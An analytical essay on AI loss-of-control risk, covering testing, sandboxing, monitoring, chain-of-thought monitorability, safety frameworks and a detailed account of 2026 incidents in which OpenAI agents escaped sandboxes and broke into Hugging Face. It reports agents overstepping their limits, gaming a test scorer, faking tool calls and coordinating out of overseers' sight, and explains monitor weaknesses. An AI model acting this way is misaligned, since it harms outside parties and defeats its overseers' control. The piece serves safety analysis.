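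Tests of behaviour can be less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that during one OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model's reasoning showed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. In Apollo's later tests of Astra, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures include only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

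How much this weakens the tests depends on how many the model recognises, and which ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 200 tests, the lab has a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance is still 87% if it recognises half of them, but only 4% if it recognises 99% of them. A large set of tests can therefore still reveal misbehaviour when the model recognises a moderate share of them, as long as it is equally likely to recognise each one. That is doubtful, because the tests that matter most for loss of control stage a chance to steal or escape, which is more conspicuous than an ordinary office task.

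In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%). Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation during simulated supply-chain tests, so some of its attacks may not reflect what it would do to real targets. But AISI also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before going beyond their assignments. A model that habitually assumes it is being tested could therefore act carelessly on real systems.

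One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from normal work, which OpenAI tried to do with a simulation based on its employees' tasks. When a judge model compared a simulated Astra record with a genuine one, it picked the simulated record as genuine 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness that Astra wrote down doesn't explain its better behaviour.

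### Isolation and security

Isolation leaves a model fewer possible routes out, and it doesn't require the lab to know what the model is trying to do. OpenAI now says it trains its most advanced models on a cluster cut off from the internet and runs their code in low-privilege sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the code from the real hardware). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when no one needs them.

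A lab also has to keep the model's weights from leaving its machines. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model and tightened the rules on who could open them.

Engineers can close only the gaps they know about, and a model that is better than they are at finding software flaws may find one they overlooked. The failures of 2026 led OpenAI to conclude that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now has teams of its strongest models attack its own defences by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Engineers can then close the gaps the models report, but a lab can't be sure that the models have found every gap, or that a stronger model in training will not find another.

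Isolation also makes an agent less useful. A coding agent that can't reach the code is safe, but it can't do its job. The lab therefore has to open the sandbox enough for the agent to use the abilities that make it valuable, which is why the later stages depend so much on monitoring.

### Monitoring what an agent does

No team of people could read everything that thousands of agents write, so labs use lightweight automatic checks to pick out what deserves a closer look. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's system. Small programs called activation probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. Cases that may need intervention go to human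 responders. The most sensitive work, including major training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

The layers are necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. If 34 of 54,218 tasks involved serious misbehaviour, a monitor that caught 95% of these cases but also flagged 1% of the harmless tasks would raise about 32 correct alarms and 542 false ones. About 1 alarm in 18 would be real, and staff who had to investigate every alarm might soon stop paying attention.

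OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes. This is a good way to find repeated behavior. If an agent did the same forbidden thing 60 times and the probes missed it every time, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one instance. If the agent did it only once, the chance would be 5%. This matters because an agent might need to copy a model's weights to an outside machine only once.

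Early tests of the system look good. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI ran its new monitors on the records of the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had designed the monitors with this incident in mind, so their success was expected. A real case in September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at it three minutes later.

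Noticing a problem helps only if somebody can then stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identity number, which the system checks before letting the model produce anything. Stopping an agent therefore doesn't depend on its own software obeying a command. If Control Room itself breaks down, it refuses all requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or reported how often it has used the system. Control Room can stop only models that run on OpenAI's own machines.

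Most of the delay comes before anyone presses the switch. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent working at ten times human speed could do ten hours of human work in that hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Checking more often would presumably cost more, so a lab under pressure from competitors might be tempted to check less.

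### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions will struggle to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. If the agent's safety research turns out badly, for example, the monitor may not be able to tell whether the agent made an honest mistake or did poor work on purpose. Reading the chain of thought can settle the question, because a model usually has to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, and it may include its reasons. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and his co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

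Chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile partly because of training. If a grader marked down suspicious reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looked innocent, whether or not the behaviour improved. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends keeping the chain of thought hidden from automated graders.

OpenAI measures monitorability with a score that, in its basic form, multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did one that could read everything. Most of the drop occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains that often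 left out the evidence the monitor needed, and the gap narrowed when Astra reasoned longer. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also control its written reasoning more precisely than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this much control might also be able to keep incriminating content out of its reasoning.

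Astra can also do more without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI cites an AISI finding that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This limits what a monitor can see, even if the reasoning that does appear is honest.

OpenAI gives two reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the worrying results came from tests where OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, and Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol did overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so a plan that needed long written reasoning should still be visible. A high-sensitivity monitor that could see both actions and reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage in one set of tests. These are good reasons to think the monitors still work for now. But the evidence that Astra breaks fewer rules comes partly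 from monitors and staged tests, and Astra's abilities make both less reliable.

Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a network passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computing before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried that other labs would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it is still looking for the cause. It has said that it will not accept further declines in monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over. It is also studying alternatives, such as monitors that read internal activity.

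### Staged access and capability thresholds

Labs release a model in stages so that they can find problems while few people depend on it. OpenAI's stages are research, internal use and external release, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. For Astra, it added an alignment test that the model had to pass before employees could use it, followed by a period of restricted use.

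This catches common faults more easily than rare ones. A standard statistical rule says that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. OpenAI's monitor found no case among the 54,218 simulated tasks in which Astra's action was part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor would have noticed every such case, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. If the public then gave the model ten million tasks a day, about 550 of them could involve such a plan. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way at each stage, and a system pursuing the strategy Bostrom calls the treacherous turn would not.

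Safety frameworks tie the stages to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous ability. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

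Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to every use of the model with tools only after deciding on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be at that level. Safeguards tied to capability thresholds may come late, because a lab usually has to train and run a model to find out how capable it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that OpenAI was planning to revise the framework.

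Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company requires a safety case review before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It extended the review to large-scale internal use for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This closes part of the gap between the checks on internal use and those on public release, but the company still judges the result itself.

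The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold that directly addresses loss of control. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks these are most likely to be systems used inside AI companies, because such systems could influence how their successors are trained and tested. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen, using evidence such as monitoring and limits on access.

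A further threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research used to assess the risk. It recommends that analysts seriously consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. The weaker-judge problem thus extends to the documents on which a company bases its decisions.

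### Anthropic's pause pledge

A threshold works only if the lab is willing to act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

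Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally." It argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It also argues that if one careful lab stopped while the others went on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply when it can be confident relevant competitors are doing the same.

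In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI gives the change qualified support, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep in practice. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

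Anthropic is right that a lone pause could leave the least careful labs in the lead. But each lab can make the same argument about the others, and then no lab pauses. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For premise 3, this makes impatience a more likely cause of failure, because a lab could detect a problem and still continue. The evidence since then is mixed, because OpenAI paused some of its training and gave up a planned release in 2026, although it had made no unconditional promise to do so.

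### Safety cases

A lab can be required to argue that a particular system is safe for a particular use, rather than rely on a list of tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with a risk of serious accidents have long used safety cases. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claim fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

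OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Labs would then face the decision long before a release review, while they are still creating the behaviour that might cause trouble. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour can appear as models become more capable.

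Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time. OpenAI also wants labs to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and to stop a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit. These measures are meant to guard against impatience as much as technical failure. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a lab could follow them all and still need a separate argument for internal use and release.

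Apollo Research is assessing four claims at OpenAI that show how such an argument can fit together:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Two of the four claims in the safety case depend on a third. The absence of subversion in tests and internal use is reassuring only if someone would have noticed it. If monitors could no longer read a model's reasoning, the claim about detection would fail, and the claims about tests and internal use would be much weaker. A good safety case makes this dependence clear, but it can't supply the missing evidence. If the system is better than its reviewers at producing convincing arguments, the reviewers also have to be careful about how much of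 the case it helped to write.

### Outside evaluators

A lab that reviews its own safety case has a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an attempt to address this. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its work from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models. Six people from Apollo would work at OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. METR would look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests might have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

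Giving independent evaluators access to a model during training is much better than letting them test the finished product for a few days. An evaluator who can see how the model changed may notice that a behaviour disappeared only when the model started to recognise the test. Independent evaluators also have less reason than the lab's staff to worry about delaying a release.

Their independence has limits, though. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

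OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall well short of this, because they are brief, restrict who the evaluators may talk to and give no access to the company's internal messages. He also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the projects are worth having and hopes they will lead to broader ones.

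Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects. This makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a friendly reviewer. But even a reviewer with complete access would have to judge a system that might be more capable than they are. They would have to rely on tests the system may recognise and on its reasoning, which it can increasingly control.

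## Cases in 2026 of agents going beyond their limits

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got out of the environments their developers had set for them and into other people's computers. These cases are mainly relevant to premise 3, that a lab's methods could fail to prevent trouble or to notice it in time. The best documented is the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim, the lab and outside investigators have all published accounts of it. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on 26 August.

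METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the roughly 1,300 agent records they had were far too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. They did not catch it lying but aren't confident they would have noticed if it had, so their figures are best read as careful estimates.

### Two months of warning signs

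OpenAI's agents get software packages from an internal server so that they don't need the internet. OpenAI says agents began misusing this server in the spring. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as an improvised message board.

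On 13 May, an agent that did have internet access found a Hugging Face user's access token, which works like a password, exposed online and used it to search the site for a missing file. The Straits Times article *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that more happened that day than OpenAI's report describes. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for ways to break in, though they saw no sign that it had succeeded.

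By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the package server that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their access until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the managers in charge of incident response had understood what the message board meant.

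The rebuild erased the agents' notes but not what the models had learned. Some of the agents that ran after the restart used a model that had trained while the message board existed. Less than two days after the new server came online, agents had again reached the internet through it. Later that day, they set up a new message board by a different method.

### The break-in and its discovery

OpenAI ran ExploitGym with its usual safeguards off, to find out the most its models could do. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 95% of those involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Events then moved quickly:

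- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the message board.
- **11 July:** Early in the morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to give up internal files. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and by the afternoon one could run its own commands there.
- **12 July:** At about 01:30 UTC, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The others went on to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines.
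- **13 July:** Agents copied private source code before Hugging Face locked them out.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents were responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on its own systems.
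- **20 July:** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were behind the break-in.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of internal files to connect the attack with its own agents, and it found the connection through a different attack. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Over the next four hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underneath the package server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

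METR doesn't know why so many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process killed them, but OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face stopped the remaining agents by locking them out. Some of these agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and at least one decided to wait in case the service recovered.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company caught the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines.

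The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to hacking tests (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

### What the agents were after

An ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. The test's creators put the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

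Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, which gave them the answer to any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. OpenAI was not using any such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

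METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. According to earlier accounts, including one from Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers to the test. The agents probably had both motives. When METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. In either case, they wanted a better score, and damage to Hugging Face was a side effect.

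They also knew they were out of bounds. The instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face lay outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part because the activity was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner as social engineering. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. This evidence counts against the view that such agents merely follow unclear instructions too literally.

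OpenAI's review of the research model's training supports premise 2's account of overreach. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common as before, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply.

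### How well the agents cooperated

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the successor gave out hundreds of assignments. METR thinks the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time.

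Some of this progress depended on agents that risked their own runs in experiments to help the others. One of them believed the scorer would reject it whatever it did, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In terms of the shutdown inequality, R was close to zero, so the agent had little to gain by continuing. A survival instinct would have made it less willing to sacrifice its run.

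The agents often coordinated badly. They overwrote each other's files and confused one another's names, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan before going ahead. By 13 July, they still had no general method for cheating on the test. They fell far short of Yudkowsky's superintelligence made of perfectly cooperating copies. But few of them refused to take part, where people in an organisation might have refused. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it.

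### Other cases

The Hugging Face break-in was one of many incidents at OpenAI, and outsiders found several of the others before the company did. Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a site where programmers download shared code. The Straits Times cites two people familiar with the RubyGems case who said OpenAI's employees learned that their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity.

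In September, OpenAI reported six new incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour and updated its framework for reporting misalignment (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). A month later, it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By the start of October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*).

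California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has tested this claim, and not every loss of control was necessarily a successful attack. The complaint also mentions the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports a further allegation that agents accessed a foreign government's health databases.

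One of the alleged incidents happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. During a training run, an agent escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. This is probably the September case in which a person began looking at the alert within minutes, which would mean that nearly all of the delay came after that.

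METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's defence against the lawsuit is partly that every large developer faces these risks and California has singled out OpenAI. That may be true, and OpenAI has also published far more about its failures than it had to, so counting known incidents is a poor way to rank the labs.

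### Pauses and changes of practice

OpenAI first paused its hacking tests after the package server crashed in early July. The pause lasted about two days, while the company fixed the flaw it knew about.

The pause after 19 July went much further. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research environment and cut off most internet traffic. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, and two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it discovered that another version from the same family was still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI had lost track of this version, which had done nothing to hide.

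On 25 September, five days after the chatbot incident, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to Infobae, California claims that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. OpenAI had meanwhile dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which probably hurt the company more than a few days without training.

Many of the protections OpenAI now relies on, including its isolated sandboxes and expanded monitoring, date from the overhaul after July. To address the human failures, OpenAI is defining which behaviours staff must report to whom, and who can order a halt. It also plans to set thresholds for stepping in during a training run rather than afterwards. This timing seems right, because by July the models had already picked up the habit of using improvised message boards.

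### How the cases compare

The table covers the five OpenAI incidents with the clearest timelines.

| Incident | How agents got past the limits | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Hugging Face, 13 May | Permitted internet access and other people's exposed credentials | An outside researcher, for much of it | More than three months |
| Takeover of the package server, 26 June | A previously unknown flaw | OpenAI, within a day | Nine days until OpenAI took the server offline |
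| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | Previously unknown flaws and exposed credentials | Hugging Face | About two days until the lockout, nine until OpenAI made the connection |
| Attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July | A published flaw in an unpatched machine, among others | OpenAI | Five and a half hours from alert to first shutdowns |
| Contact with an outside chatbot, 20 September | An escape from a sandbox that OpenAI had strengthened | OpenAI, within minutes | Two hours, according to California |

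OpenAI noticed three of the five incidents itself, and its response time in those three fell from nine days to a few hours. That is progress, although three cases are few and the figure of a few hours comes from the complaint. The list also leaves out the incidents that OpenAI found months late, which would make its detection record look worse.

In most of these cases, the limits were partly misconfigured and partly overcome. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to the package server and had not installed a fix for a published flaw. But agents also found previously unknown flaws, including some in another company's software. CSIRO's example of developers who mistakenly gave agents access to real systems is closer to pure misconfiguration. More careful engineers can remove most misconfigurations, but agents will probably find more unknown flaws as they improve.

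OpenAI's report describes no attempt by an agent to stop people from switching it off. The closest case to resistance in 2026 is the agent that ignored the Meta safety director's orders to stop. OpenAI's agents did, however, restore their internet access after the July rebuild. On 19 July, agents using a different model regained administrator control with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. No single agent had to keep running for this to happen, so stopping the active agents did not end the problem.

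### Warning or ordinary security failure?

The Hugging Face incident involved problems familiar to any security team. Staff dismissed an alert, passwords were exposed on the internet, and a patch was missing. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program from 1988 that he calls another "experiment that escaped the lab". The internet survived the worm, and people learned to defend against others like it.

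OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also notes that these agents lacked the protections its customers get. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from its public products made agents more than 99% less likely to break into systems outside their task.

That is encouraging for customers, but loss of control is a greater danger inside the lab, where models run with fewer safeguards. "Rare" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Agents had been misusing the package server for months and started again within days of the rebuild. If California's figure is even roughly right, OpenAI lost control of agents dozens of times. Some of these incidents may share a cause, such as the same model or server, so they aren't 80 independent pieces of evidence,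 but there are still too many to explain by one bad week in July.

This security failure also differed from earlier ones. An ordinary misconfiguration can go unnoticed for years because it does no harm until an attacker looks for it. Here the lab had filled its own network with thousands of agents capable of attacking it, and every impossible task gave them a reason to look for weaknesses. The agents also invented new methods as old ones stopped working, whereas the Morris worm could use only the tricks its author had written into it.

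OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to IBTimes UK, and the evidence supports that description on premise 3. The lab had the relevant alerts and misread them. This was partly a technical failure, because nobody had a monitor that could explain what the agents were doing, and partly a failure of judgement, because staff saw agents breaking rules and let the test continue. The incident is a weaker warning about hidden long-term aims, because METR found agents that were trying to pass a test and said so openly in their reasoning.

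### What short escapes can show about abler systems

The alarming findings carry over to stronger systems more easily than the reassuring ones do. If these agents could find unknown flaws in their own sandbox and in another company's servers, a more capable model presumably could too, though better training may make it less inclined to try.

The reassuring findings depend on agent behavior that might change. METR could reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote down their plans and mostly did not try to hide from people, though they did try to deceive the scorer they imagined. About 7% of the records METR examined contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it acknowledges that it might have missed better ones. An agent with the same skill and a reason to deceive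 investigators would leave a much less useful record.

Known incidents are also a biased sample, since they include only those that somebody noticed. A method biologists use to count fish in a lake could help estimate the total. Suppose a lab finds 80 incidents, outsiders independently find 10, and 8 of those 10 are already on the lab's list. This suggests that the lab has caught about 80% of incidents and that the total is around 100. If only 4 of the 10 were on the list, the estimate would be 200. The method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find, which fails for the agents that matter most, because a well-hidden escape would be on neither list. The RubyGems case shows at least that OpenAI's own list was incomplete.

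The July incident suggests that labs should change how they test stronger models. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what happened on the message board, where agents took on work from one another and treated the group's approval as permission. This gap in testing matters more as a lab runs more agents at once.

Premise 4 remains almost untested. The agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention any copy of the model leaving OpenAI's machines. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could have stopped it at any moment by switching off its own computers. Nobody yet knows how hard it would be to recover a model that was running elsewhere and had a reason to stay there.

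## Whether police, regulators and governments could stop such a system

Premise 4, that outside institutions could not restore control without intolerable harm or expense, matters most for a system running on computers that its lab does not control. To stop such a system, the authorities would have to notice its activity, work out what was behind it, obtain the legal power to act, find the computers, shut them down and make sure no copy of the system remained.

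If each of these six steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the response would work only 53% of the time. But officials can often make up for a failure at one step by accepting more damage at another, so missing information tends to make a response more damaging before it makes it impossible. If they can't tell which machines in a data centre are running the system, they can cut off the building, and if they don't know which building it is in, they can cut off a region.

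### How the authorities would find out

The police do not watch the inside of AI labs, so they learn about an incident when somebody reports it. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters) reports that in July the victim, Hugging Face, had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it about the hack. This account comes from one unnamed person. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" in the article without identifying any.

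Four days before OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face announced that it had gone to law enforcement, so the order of events does not depend on the unnamed source. The Reuters account is needed only to identify the agency as the FBI. Satter and colleagues could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

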